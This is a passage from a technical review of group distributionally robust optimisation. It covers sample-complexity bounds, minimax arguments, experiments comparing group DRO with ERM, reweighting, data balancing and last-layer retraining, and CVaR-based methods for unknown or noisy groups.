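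The adversary's task then resembles a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler sees only the payout of the slot machine just played. The standard correction divides the observed loss by the probability of drawing that group. A loss of 0.9 becomes 1.8 if that probability is 0.5, but 18 if it is 0.05, so the estimates can be very noisy. With a suitable bandit algorithm, Soma and colleagues derive a requirement of order m/ε².

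Zhang, Zhao and colleagues object that this derivation bounds the error only against weights chosen independently of the final model, whereas the worst group depends on that model. Suppose training is equally likely to end with risks of 0.6 and 0.4 on two groups or with the reverse. Each group has an expected risk of 0.5, but the largest risk is always 0.6. To allow for this, they use the bandit algorithm Exp3-IX, which adds a small constant to the probability before dividing by it. This introduces a slight bias but prevents extreme estimates. The table compares the methods, treating B, G and M as constants.

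| Method | Examples per step | Examples needed for error ε |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform choice of group | 1 | m² log m/ε² |
| One example from every group | m | m log m/ε² |
| Group drawn from q, original analysis (disputed) | 1 | m/ε² |
| Group drawn from q, Exp3-IX | 1 | m log m/ε² |
| Lower bound for any method | any | m/ε² |

The lower bound, also due to Soma and colleagues, uses a model with one parameter θ between 0 and 1. Group m has risk ½ + δθ, and every other group has risk ½ + δ(1 − θ). The ½ is the average of a fair coin flip included in each loss. The best choice is θ = ½, which gives a largest risk of ½ + δ/2. No matter how an algorithm spreads its T draws, some group other than m gets at most T/(m − 1) of them on average. If that group's coin were biased enough to raise its risk by δ, the best choice would be θ = 1. For every θ, the largest risk is at least δ/4 above the optimum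 in one of the two cases, so to do better the algorithm has to tell a fair coin from a biased one. That takes about 1/δ² flips for that group, and therefore about m/δ² draws in all.

Soma and colleagues compared their methods with the original algorithm on the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict from census records of 48,842 people whether someone earns more than $50,000. They formed six groups by race and sex and trained linear models for two million steps. All the methods converged at roughly the predicted 1/√T rate, but theirs were faster. On synthetic data, their advantage grew as the number of groups rose from 10 to 100. They used batches of 10, and larger batches improved neither the results nor the stability. The noise may therefore be easier to control in a convex problem than in a network with rare groups.

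These methods assume that one can draw unlimited examples from every group. On Waterbirds, drawing one new image from every group at each step would exhaust the smallest group after 56 steps, with only 224 of the 4,795 images used. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error would be of order 1/√56, or 0.13. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues instead propose batches in proportion to the groups' sizes, with about 62 landbirds on land (the largest group) for every waterbird on land (the smallest). The order of the error then falls to 1/56 + 1/√3,498, or about 0.035, for the largest group, while for the smallest it is 0.15. Their guarantee applies to a version of group DRO that multiplies each group's risk by a scale factor.

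A longer paper, *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023), also removes the need to choose T in advance. Its method shrinks the step sizes during training, so the guarantee applies whenever the user stops, but with extra logarithmic factors.

The lower bound for fresh draws does not apply to a fixed training set of n examples, because an algorithm can look up every loss. Carmon and Hausler replace the maximum with a smooth approximation and solve a series of problems, each confined to a small region around the current parameters. Their method needs about n/ε^(2/3) + 1/ε² loss and gradient evaluations, ignoring logarithms. At ε = 0.01 with 4,795 examples, this is fewer than m/ε² only when the number of groups, m, is more than about ten.

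### Decentralised training and least squares

In some applications the groups are separate data holders, such as hospitals that can't pool their records. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization over Decentralized Networks*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2026) study m workers that each hold one group's data and a copy of the model. In one version, a server stores only the m group weights. Each worker sends the server its current loss, receives its weight, and exchanges gradient information with its neighbours.

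Nobody can measure how one worker's model performs on another worker's data, so Bai and colleagues use each worker's loss on its own data instead and bound the resulting error by G times the distance between the workers' models. For convex losses, they prove that every worker's own averaged model approaches the optimum at the rate √(log m/T). Earlier decentralised methods had guarantees only for the average of all the workers' models, and for an objective that penalised uneven group weights.

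The structure of linear regression allows faster methods. *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights* (Manoj and Patel, 2026) minimises the largest group's mean squared error by solving a sequence of linear systems. The method needs about min(d, m)^(1/3)/ε^(2/3) solves to bring the worst group's root-mean-square error within a factor 1 + ε of the best possible, where m is the number of groups and d is the number of independent features. A standard interior-point method needs about √m. With 10,000 groups, 100 features and ε = 0.1, these formulas give about 22 solves for the new method and 100 for the interior-point method.

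The comparison leaves out logarithmic factors, and the full bound of Manoj and Patel contains a logarithm raised to the power 14/3. The figures therefore show how the number of solves scales but can't be used to estimate how many a real dataset would need. The better scaling removes an oddity of the interior-point bound, which rises tenfold if every group is listed 100 times, even though the problem stays the same.

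### Which assumptions neural networks violate

Neural networks mainly violate the assumption of convexity. Swapping two hidden units of a network, together with their connections, doesn't change its outputs, so a trained network has many equivalent parameter settings. Halfway between two settings that differ by one such swap, the swapped units are identical, and the loss is usually higher than at either setting, which is impossible for a convex loss.

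The guarantee also applies to the average of all the parameters visited in training, and without convexity that average may be a poor model even if the individual ones are good. In their main comparison, Sagawa and colleagues instead kept the network from the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy. The bounds on the loss and its gradient are less of an obstacle. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, but restricting the size of the parameters and the inputs would give it one. The constants might then be enormous. Sagawa and colleagues therefore rely on experiments to show that the algorithm works for networks.

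Theory for non-convex losses exists, but its guarantees are weaker. Cao, Li and colleagues analysed a single neuron with squared loss and arbitrary label noise in *Robust Learning of A Group DRO Neuron* (2026). Their algorithm finds a neuron whose error is within a constant factor of the best one's under the worst-case group weights. That error doesn't shrink to zero with more training, and the result doesn't cover deep networks such as ResNet50.

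*A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (Khan and Xu, 2026) covers a much wider class of losses but guarantees only an approximately stationary point, where small changes by either player bring almost no first-order improvement. Because the adversary's objective in group DRO is linear in the weights, the result implies that finding such a point takes computation of order √n/ε⁴ for smooth losses and n training examples, where ε measures how close the point is to stationary. It does not bound how far the worst-group risk is from the best achievable.

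### Fixed importance weights

A simpler method, importance weighting, fixes the group weights w_g before training and minimises Σ_g w_g R_g(θ) without an adversary. The question is whether some fixed weights lead to the group DRO solution.

For convex losses they do. Suppose the loss is continuous and convex in θ, and θ ranges over a closed, bounded, convex set. Let θ* minimise the largest group risk, and let q* be the weights that maximise min_θ L(θ, q). Under these conditions the minimax theorem says that the order of play doesn't matter:

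max_q min_θ L(θ, q) = min_θ max_q L(θ, q).

It follows that

min_θ L(θ, q*) = max_q L(θ*, q) ≥ L(θ*, q*) ≥ min_θ L(θ, q*).

The two ends are equal, so every inequality is an equality. In particular, L(θ*, q*) = min_θ L(θ, q*), so θ* minimises the average loss with the weights fixed at q*. The pair (θ*, q*) is a saddle point, where neither player can gain by changing only its own choice.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter θ between 0 and 1, and its risk is θ² on group A and (1 − θ)² + 0.2 on group B. Group A makes up 90% of the training data.

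| Weights on A and B | Best θ | Risk on A | Risk on B | Largest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 (ERM) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 (q*) | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

A common choice is to weight all groups equally, which means weighting each example by the inverse of its group's size. Equal weights help a great deal here but miss the optimum, because q* depends on the losses as well as the group sizes. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, equal weights did slightly worse than group DRO on two datasets and much worse on the third. Finding q* in advance requires solving the adversary's side of the group DRO problem, so it is no easier than running the online algorithm, which looks for θ* and q* together.

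Minimising the weighted loss may not minimise the worst-group risk, even with the optimal weights q*. If the two groups have risks θ and 1 − θ, the largest risk is minimised at θ = 0.5, where it equals 0.5, and q* is (0.5, 0.5). But with these weights the loss is 0.5 for every θ, so minimising it could return θ = 0, where the largest risk is 1.

When the loss is non-convex, there may be no weights for which minimising the weighted loss gives the group DRO solution. Sagawa and colleagues show this with two equally common data points, z₁ and z₂, and one parameter between 0 and 1. The group DRO solution θ* has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but minimising the weighted loss gives either θ₁ or θ₂ for every choice of weights, and both have a worst-case loss of 1.0. They present the loss curves in a graph, but the values below are enough to reproduce the effect, provided no other parameter setting has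 a lower weighted loss or worst-case loss.

| Setting | Loss on z₁ | Loss on z₂ | Worst case | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| θ* | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| θ₂ | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

If z₁ has a weight w₁ of at least one half, the weighted loss at θ₁ is 1 − w₁, which is at most 0.5. If z₂ has the larger weight, the weighted loss at θ₂ is likewise at most 0.5. The weighted loss at θ* is always 0.6, so θ* does not minimise the weighted loss for any choice of weights. This could not happen with convex losses, because the midpoint of θ₁ and θ₂ would have a loss of at most 0.5 on both points, and so a lower worst-case loss than θ*.

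The saddle-point argument fails here because the order of play now matters. The adversary can guarantee a loss of 0.6 by moving after the learner, but only 0.5 by choosing weights first. Under regularity conditions, θ* is still a stationary point of the weighted loss for some weights, as Sagawa and colleagues note, so gradient descent might stop there even though it isn't the minimum. The counterexample rules out recovering θ* by fully minimising a fixed weighted loss, but neither it nor the convergence proof shows that the online algorithm would find θ*.

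## Does group DRO still help when a network fits all its training data?

Group DRO loses much of its advantage over ERM when a network fits all its training data. A model with zero loss on every training example minimises both the average loss and the largest group loss, so the two objectives no longer favour different models. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues avoided this by regularising so strongly that the network could not fit everything, and group DRO then beat ERM by 11 to 41 percentage points on the worst group. Later studies came close to its results on the image datasets with simpler methods, but its lead on MultiNLI has shrunk less.

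### Zero loss in every group

Suppose a network's average training loss is ε. This is the average of the group losses, weighted by p_g. Since no loss is negative, the loss on group g is at most ε/p_g. For the smallest Waterbirds group, this limit is about 86ε, so an average loss of 0.0001 guarantees a loss below 0.009 on every group. As ε goes to zero, so does the largest group loss, and ERM minimises the group DRO objective without using group labels.

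A group's risk on new data is its training loss plus a generalisation gap,

δ_g = R_g(θ) − R̂_g(θ),

where R̂_g is the average loss over the group's training examples. When every R̂_g is zero, the group risks are simply the gaps, and the training objective contains no information about them. A network can classify all 56 training images of waterbirds on land correctly and still fail on new ones.

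*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how this happens with a toy example. Each data point has a core feature that determines its label, a spurious feature that usually agrees with the label, and 1,200 features of pure noise. A linear classifier trained with ERM uses the spurious feature to classify most points, because its larger scale makes it quicker to learn, and memorises the exceptions from their noise. It then does badly on new points from the minority groups, even though a classifier using only the core feature would misclassify about one point in 10¹¹.

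### Three levels of regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues started from pretrained networks, using ResNet50 for Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT for MultiNLI. With standard regularisation, they trained for 300 epochs (passes over the data) on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI.

They then tried two ways of preventing a perfect fit. The first was to strengthen the ℓ2 penalty, which adds λ‖θ‖² to the loss to discourage large parameters, by raising λ from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The second was to stop training early, after one epoch on the image datasets and three on MultiNLI. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

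| Dataset and regularisation | Training: ERM | Training: group DRO | Test: ERM | Test: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong ℓ2 | 35.7 | 97.5 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 7.1 | 74.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard | 99.9 | 100.0 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong ℓ2 | 40.4 | 93.4 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 14.2 | 85.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
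| MultiNLI, standard | 99.9 | 99.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 78.6 | 83.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard regularisation, ERM and group DRO both gave near-perfect training accuracy on every group and much lower test accuracy on the worst one. Sagawa and colleagues write that the two kinds of model performed similarly and that group DRO brought no improvement. That is true of CelebA and MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds worst-group accuracy was 16.9 points higher with group DRO, a gap too large to be explained by the test set's sampling error of about two points. But a ResNet50 that Chakraborty and colleagues trained with ERM reached 76.8% on the same group, almost exactly the group DRO figure. The gap may therefore be due as much to an unusually poor ERM result as to the objective.

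With stronger regularisation, group DRO did much better than ERM on the worst group. The network could no longer fit every training example, and the objective determined which ones it got wrong. ERM's errors fell on the small groups, which hardly affect the average. On Waterbirds, the strong penalty cut ERM's worst-group training accuracy from 100% to 35.7%, although its average training accuracy was still 97.6%. Group DRO kept worst-group training accuracy at 97.5%, and most of that accuracy carried over to the test set.

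The 63-point difference between 21.3% and 84.6% overstates the benefit of group DRO, because on both image datasets ERM did better on the worst group with standard regularisation than with that penalty. Group DRO's best result is higher than ERM's best result in the table by 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI.

With early stopping, group DRO's average test accuracy was only slightly below ERM's, by 0.6 percentage points on Waterbirds, 2.8 on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI. The right kind of regularisation depended on the model. Sagawa and colleagues tried seven ℓ2 penalties on BERT, from 0.01 to 10, and none improved worst-group accuracy, but stopping after three epochs raised it by 11 points.

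### Adjusting for group size

Even with a strong penalty, the generalisation gap differed between groups. On Waterbirds, the smallest group's accuracy was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, but the largest group's was only 1.0 point lower. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an estimate of the gap to each group's training loss and minimised

max_g { R̂_g(θ) + C/√n_g },

where n_g is the number of training examples in group g and C is a constant chosen by validation. The square root comes from standard generalisation bounds, which shrink in the same way as a sample grows.

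The best value for Waterbirds was C = 2, which adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjusted losses are equal only when the smaller group's training loss is 0.23 lower, so training continues to fit that group after the unadjusted losses are equal. In ERM, the same terms would add up to a constant and have no effect.

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, cutting worst-group error by more than a third, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gaps varied less, worst-group accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.8% and the average barely changed. Too large an adjustment is harmful. With C = 4 on Waterbirds, the small groups improved but the large ones got worse.

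### Group DRO against upweighting

Fixed weights are a simpler way to give small groups more influence, but for non-convex losses no choice of weights is guaranteed to give the group DRO solution. Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with upweighting, in which they sampled every group with equal probability. For each method they searched over ℓ2 penalties and kept the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, with average accuracy in brackets.

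| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 (97.0) | 88.0 (95.1) | 91.4 (93.5) |
| CelebA | 47.8 (94.9) | 83.3 (92.9) | 88.9 (92.9) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 (82.8) | 64.8 (81.2) | 77.7 (81.4) |

On the two image datasets, upweighting alone achieved more than 85% of group DRO's gain over ERM. The remaining differences were 3.4 points on Waterbirds and 5.6 on CelebA, each no more than about twice its standard error. Group DRO was also tuned over more settings. To limit this advantage, Sagawa and colleagues tried group adjustments with only one penalty per dataset, but group DRO still had eight combinations, compared with three for each other method.

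None of this explains the result on MultiNLI, where upweighting scored 64.8%, slightly worse than ERM, and group DRO scored 77.7%. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that upweighting overemphasised the rare group, hurting performance on the others. Unlike upweighting, which uses fixed weights, group DRO can lower a group's weight once it no longer needs the extra emphasis.

### Why the weights can stop mattering

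In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the choice of weights does not affect the final model. They consider methods that, at each step t, give example i a weight w_i(t), with the weights summing to one, and take a gradient step on the weighted loss. These methods include ERM, fixed importance weights, group DRO and DRO over a divergence ball.

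The simplest case is a linear model with more parameters than training examples. Its output for an input x is the inner product ⟨θ, x⟩. With squared loss, the update is

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η_θ Σᵢ w_i(t) (⟨θ_t, xᵢ⟩ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

Every step adds a linear combination of the training inputs x₁, …, xₙ to the parameters, so the total change is also a linear combination of those inputs, however the examples are weighted. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination makes the model fit every label. Any weighting scheme that brings the training loss to zero, including ERM's equal weighting, must therefore end at that model.

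Suppose there are two training examples with three features, x₁ = (1, 0, 1) with label 1 and x₂ = (0, 1, 1) with label −1. Infinitely many models fit both, because θ = (1 − c, −1 − c, c) works for any number c. But training that starts from zero can reach only models of the form ax₁ + bx₂ = (a, b, a + b), and of these only (1, −1, 0) fits both labels. Changing the first example's weight from 1% to 99% affects the path training takes and how long it takes, but training still ends at that same model.

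The argument assumes that the training loss goes to zero. Zhai and colleagues prove that it will if the learning rate is small enough and each example's weight settles at a positive value. Group DRO's weights can settle because its update multiplies them by exp(η_q ℓ), which approaches 1 as the losses vanish. To check this, they trained a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

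Classification with the logistic loss works differently, because the loss approaches zero without reaching it and the parameters grow without limit. Zhai and colleagues show that for linear models the direction of θ still converges to the same limit under every scheme whose weights settle at positive values. This limit gives the max-margin classifier, which maximises the smallest distance by which any training example is on the correct side of the boundary.

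A rough calculation shows why. Late in training, the weighted loss on an example with output margin M is about w e^{−M}, which equals e^{−(M − log w)}. Multiplying an example's weight by 86 therefore has the same effect as reducing its margin by log 86, or about 4.5. This fixed difference becomes negligible as the margins grow into the hundreds.

### How far the theory reaches

Zhai and colleagues extend the squared-loss result to neural networks by using the fact that a very wide network behaves almost like a linear model in its parameters throughout training. They prove that, in the limit of infinite training time, the outputs of the reweighted network and the ERM network differ by at most a constant times width^(−1/4). Making the network 16 times as wide halves this bound.

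The proof requires a fully connected network with a smooth activation function and a final layer whose weights start at zero. ResNet50 is convolutional, its activation function has a kink at zero, and in these experiments it starts from pretrained weights, so it meets none of these conditions. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that results for very wide networks may not transfer to ordinary ones. The theorem also assumes very long training, so it does not contradict Sagawa and colleagues' early-stopping results.

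Zhai and colleagues also analyse training with a regularisation penalty (μ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², where θ₀ is the starting point. They show that if the training loss still falls below ε, the network's outputs are within about √ε of those of unregularised ERM. A weak penalty therefore makes little difference. In the six-image experiment, the three methods still converged to the same parameters with μ = 0.1, but not with μ = 10. The penalty changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to make the training fit noticeably worse, as it was in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. Even then, the theorem does not establish whether the resulting model is better.

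The theorem on wide networks requires a penalty for the logistic loss, because without one the parameters grow too large for the linear approximation to hold. With a weak penalty, the network gives the same labels as the max-margin version of its linear approximation on all inputs far enough from the max-margin boundary.

Zhai and colleagues mention changing the loss function as a possible remedy. Other researchers had shown that the weights still affect linear classifiers if the loss falls as 1/M^α, where M is the margin, instead of exponentially. With α = 1 and orthogonal training inputs of equal norm, an example with 86 times the weight gets a margin about 4.4 times as large. A different approach adjusts the model's outputs during training to require larger margins for small groups.

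### Balancing the groups by sampling

If weights matter less as training continues, one alternative is to remove examples. Idrissi and colleagues tested this by randomly discarding data until every group was the size of the smallest. This left 224 of 4,795 images in Waterbirds, 5,548 of 162,770 images in CelebA, and 9,126 of 206,175 sentence pairs in MultiNLI. They also tested balanced sampling, which keeps all the data but draws from each group equally often, much like Sagawa and colleagues' upweighting.

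They added a fourth dataset, CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments and the groups depend on whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. The table gives mean worst-group test accuracy in percent.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean of the four |
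|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Balanced sampling | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Discarding data | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO has the highest mean only because of MultiNLI. Over the other three datasets, group DRO and balanced sampling both average 81.3%, and discarding data averages 82.2%. Idrissi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among these three methods except on MultiNLI. Training is also much faster when discarding data, with a median of 5 minutes per epoch against 39 for group DRO.

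ERM reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA in the second study, far above the 63.7% and 47.8% that Sagawa and colleagues got from their tuned ERM. On CelebA, the selected ERM model used an ℓ2 coefficient (0.1) and a batch size (128) that Sagawa and colleagues had also tried, but ten times their learning rate. Much of the original gap between ERM and group DRO on these two datasets may therefore come from training settings. Group DRO's lead over ERM on Waterbirds falls from 27.7 points in the first study to 1.6 in the second, which is less than the variation between group DRO's runs.

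On MultiNLI, by contrast, group DRO beat balancing by a large margin in both studies. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that balancing is too drastic for this dataset. Only about 7% of its training sentences contain one of the negation words, so the spurious correlation doesn't help on most examples and the model has to learn other features anyway. Discarding 96% of the data to remove a mild correlation would then do more harm than good. Balanced sampling with early stopping has a similar effect, since a short run draws only some of the majority examples. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it by varying the strength of the correlation.

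When the comparison allowed only models with a weak ℓ2 penalty and no early stopping, group DRO's mean fell from 80.5% to 70.2%, balanced sampling's from 78.4% to 66.4% and ERM's from 73.5% to 64.1%. Discarding data lost only 1.5 points, and its mean of 77.3% was well above the others.

Zhai and colleagues' theory would suggest roughly this pattern. A discarded example has zero weight, so the condition that every weight stays positive fails, and the model no longer has to fit that example. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that for max-margin classifiers, balancing the groups by discarding examples can reduce worst-group error when the data have heavy tails. But group DRO's remaining six-point lead over ERM indicates that practical networks do not fully reach the limit the theory describes.

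### Retraining only the last layer

Another possibility is that ERM already learns the features it needs but combines them badly. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by replacing the Waterbirds backgrounds with plain grey. An ERM-trained ResNet50 with 73.8% worst-group accuracy on the usual test images reached 93.7% on the grey ones. Even a network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background went from 38.4% to 94%. Both results are close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start, so the networks had learned to recognise the birds but relied too much on the background.

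Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), replaces the last layer of an ERM-trained network with a new one trained on equal numbers of examples from each group. The rest of the network stays fixed, so this amounts to logistic regression on the network's features. The balanced data come from the validation set, and the final layer averages the results from ten random balanced subsets. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent.

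| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

DFR was within two points of group DRO on three datasets but three points below it on MultiNLI. The comparison is indirect, because the group DRO figures for Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI are identical to those Sagawa and colleagues published in 2019. Still, if retraining the last layer does as well on the image datasets, it is hard to argue that group DRO is necessary for them. Kirichenko and colleagues also cite later work led by Izmailov, which found that ERM's features were highly competitive with group DRO's.

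Retraining the last layer on held-out data worked much better than reusing the training set. This makes sense if the network already fits the training set, since its features may separate those examples by memorisation. On held-out examples the loss isn't zero, so the group balance can again affect the result.

The features are not always good enough for last-layer retraining to work well. Kirichenko and colleagues built images with a digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit perfectly predicted the vehicle in training, a new last layer could not recover the vehicle with high accuracy. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, 2023) found that on medical data DFR can improve performance on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

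### What the validation labels contribute

All these comparisons use group labels in the validation set, even for ERM. Idrissi and colleagues measured how much this helps by using average validation accuracy instead to choose settings and stopping times. The table gives the mean worst-group test accuracy over their four datasets.

| Method | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy |
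|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| Balanced sampling | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Discarding data | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 65.6 |

Using group labels for validation improved results more than using the group DRO objective. ERM with settings chosen for the worst group scored 73.5%, while group DRO with settings chosen for the average scored 65.6%. When both methods used the same selection rule, group DRO led ERM by only 7 or 8 points. An "ERM" result in this literature may therefore depend on extensive use of group labels, so a small gap between it and group DRO does not mean that ordinary training would do as well.

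The balanced Waterbirds validation set also makes selection easier. It is a quarter the size of the training set, so with the training set's group proportions it would contain only about 14 waterbirds on land. One extra error among 14 images would change the group's accuracy by 7 points, more than most of the differences between methods. Balancing the backgrounds raises the group's size to about 140 images. For MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues moved data from training to validation and testing, which gave the smallest group roughly 600 validation examples. They would expect tuning to be harder and noisier without these measures.

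Methods that depend on precise stopping gain more from a reliable validation set. Idrissi and colleagues found that group DRO and balanced sampling often reached their best worst-group accuracy early and then declined. Discarding data gave more stable results over long runs. DFR trains on the validation images, whereas group DRO only uses them to choose settings, so DFR's lead of 1.5 points on Waterbirds could come from this extra balanced data. But DFR needs no group labels for the training set, which is a practical advantage when labelling is expensive.

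### Evaluations from 2026

Newer papers often repeat the old comparisons. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a method for reducing spurious correlations by generating data, lists worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 92.9% for DFR and 89.9% for group DRO. On CelebA it lists 88.3% for DFR and 88.9% for group DRO. The DFR figures and their standard deviations match those of Kirichenko and colleagues exactly, so they are probably not new measurements.

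More recent experiments are somewhat more favourable to group DRO. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared correction methods on small training sets, most with 800 examples. Group DRO generally improved the average of the group accuracies more than DFR did, probably because it can change the whole network, not just the last layer. On one dataset of simple shapes, however, the gain for minority groups came with lower confidence and sometimes lower accuracy on the majority. The study also suggests that a few minority examples may not represent their group well, which would limit any method that relies on them.

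Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, replaced manual tuning of group DRO with a second optimisation problem. They penalise the adversary for uneven weights, so that it maximises

Σ_g q_g R̂_g(θ) − (γ/2) Σ_g (q_g − 1/m)².

With γ = 0 this objective is group DRO, and with a very large γ all groups have nearly equal weight. For two groups with losses of 0.1 and 0.9, the second group gets 90% of the weight at γ = 1 and 60% at γ = 4. The lower-level problem fits the last layer to the training data with this objective. The upper-level problem chooses γ and the rest of the network to minimise the largest group loss on the validation set.

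According to Shen and colleagues, existing methods already perform similarly when only the group proportions change, and further tuning brings no improvement. They therefore tested on data where the content of a minority group changes too. In their version of CelebA, for instance, the blond men wear glasses only in the test set. Worst-group accuracy there was 59.2% with standard group DRO and 77.0% with the bilevel version. On CivilComments, the bilevel version raised worst-group accuracy from 34.8% to 57.9%, but average accuracy fell from 87.8% to 79.1%.

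These gains cannot be attributed to better tuning alone, because the bilevel method trains most of the network on validation data that standard group DRO uses only for selection. Shen and colleagues' ablation supports this. In an extended method that also allows for changes within groups, learning the robustness settings gave 81.8% on CelebA, while choosing them by grid search inside the same bilevel framework gave 82.1%. Their generalisation bound still depends on the size of the smallest validation group, so that group needs enough labelled examples even when the settings are learned automatically.

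## What can be done when the groups are unknown or mislabelled?

Training without group labels can still limit the largest group risk by concentrating on the examples with the highest losses. But examples with wrong target labels also have high losses, and the loss alone does not distinguish them from examples in a neglected group. Several methods therefore restrict which examples the adversary can emphasise. On standard benchmarks, the better methods recover most of group DRO's gain in worst-group accuracy, although these results still depend on group labels in the validation set. Inaccurate group labels can also be useful, depending on how well the labelled groups isolate the examples the model fails on.

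### An upper bound without group labels

The bound uses CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction α of the distribution. If every group has a share of at least α, then

R_g(θ) ≤ CVaR_α(θ) for every group g.

To prove this, recall that the density ratio r_g = dP_g/dP is at most 1/p_g, and therefore at most 1/α. For any number η,

R_g = η + E_{P_g}[ℓ − η]
≤ η + E_{P_g}[(ℓ − η)₊]
= η + E_P[r_g (ℓ − η)₊]
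≤ η + (1/α) E_P[(ℓ − η)₊].

The first inequality replaces negative values of ℓ − η with zero, and the second uses the limit on r_g. The bound holds for every η, so it holds for the η that minimises the last line, and that minimum is CVaR_α.

Zhai and colleagues, who introduced DORO, prove the same result by writing P as a mixture in which P_g has a share of exactly α. They also show that CVaR_α never exceeds the worst case over their chi-squared ball of radius (1/α − 1)², so CVaR gives the tighter bound. The user needs only a lower limit on the smallest group's share, not the number of groups.

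The bound can be very loose. In the earlier comparison of two classifiers, the groups had shares of 90% and 10%. With the 0-1 loss, CVaR at α = 0.1 is ten times the average error rate, capped at 1. The classifier whose only errors are on half of the small group has a CVaR of 0.5, equal to its worst-group risk. The classifier that gets 8% of each group wrong has a CVaR of 0.8, ten times its worst-group risk. Minimising CVaR therefore selects the first classifier, as the theorem of Hu and colleagues would predict, even though the second is far better on the worst group.

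Label errors can also fill the worst fraction α. If 2% of the Waterbirds training labels were wrong, about 96 images would be mislabelled, more than the 56 images of waterbirds on land. A model that confidently recognised every bird would have its highest losses on those 96 images. With α set to 1.2%, the smallest group's share of the training data, the adversary would put all its weight on label errors.

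### Discarding the highest losses

Zhai and colleagues found this kind of failure on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a person will reoffend within two years. It had 5,049 training examples and four overlapping groups (White, other races, male and female). Networks trained with CVaR or a chi-squared ball were less accurate than those trained with ERM, both on average and on the worst group, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. The DRO loss fell steadily throughout, so the optimisation itself seemed to be working.

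To see whether outliers were responsible, they trained an ERM model, deleted the 200 training examples with the highest losses, and did this five times. On the remaining 4,049 examples, both forms of DRO became accurate and stable. They then flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random. This hardly affected ERM, but DRO became unstable again and much less accurate.

The flipped labels are the stronger evidence because they are certainly errors, while the deleted examples may not have been errors at all. ERM predicts only about 69% of outcomes correctly on this dataset, so many of the high-loss examples are probably people whose behaviour was hard to predict from their records.

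DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation) assumes that a fraction ε of the training data comes from an arbitrary outlier distribution. For each model, it discards the fraction ε with the highest losses and takes the worst case over the rest. In practice, it does this within each batch. In a batch of 200 examples, with ε = 0.01 and α = 0.1, the CVaR version discards the two highest losses and trains on roughly the next 20.

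Zhai and colleagues prove a version of the CVaR bound for contaminated data. If the mean squared loss under the clean distribution is at most σ², the largest group risk is at most the larger of

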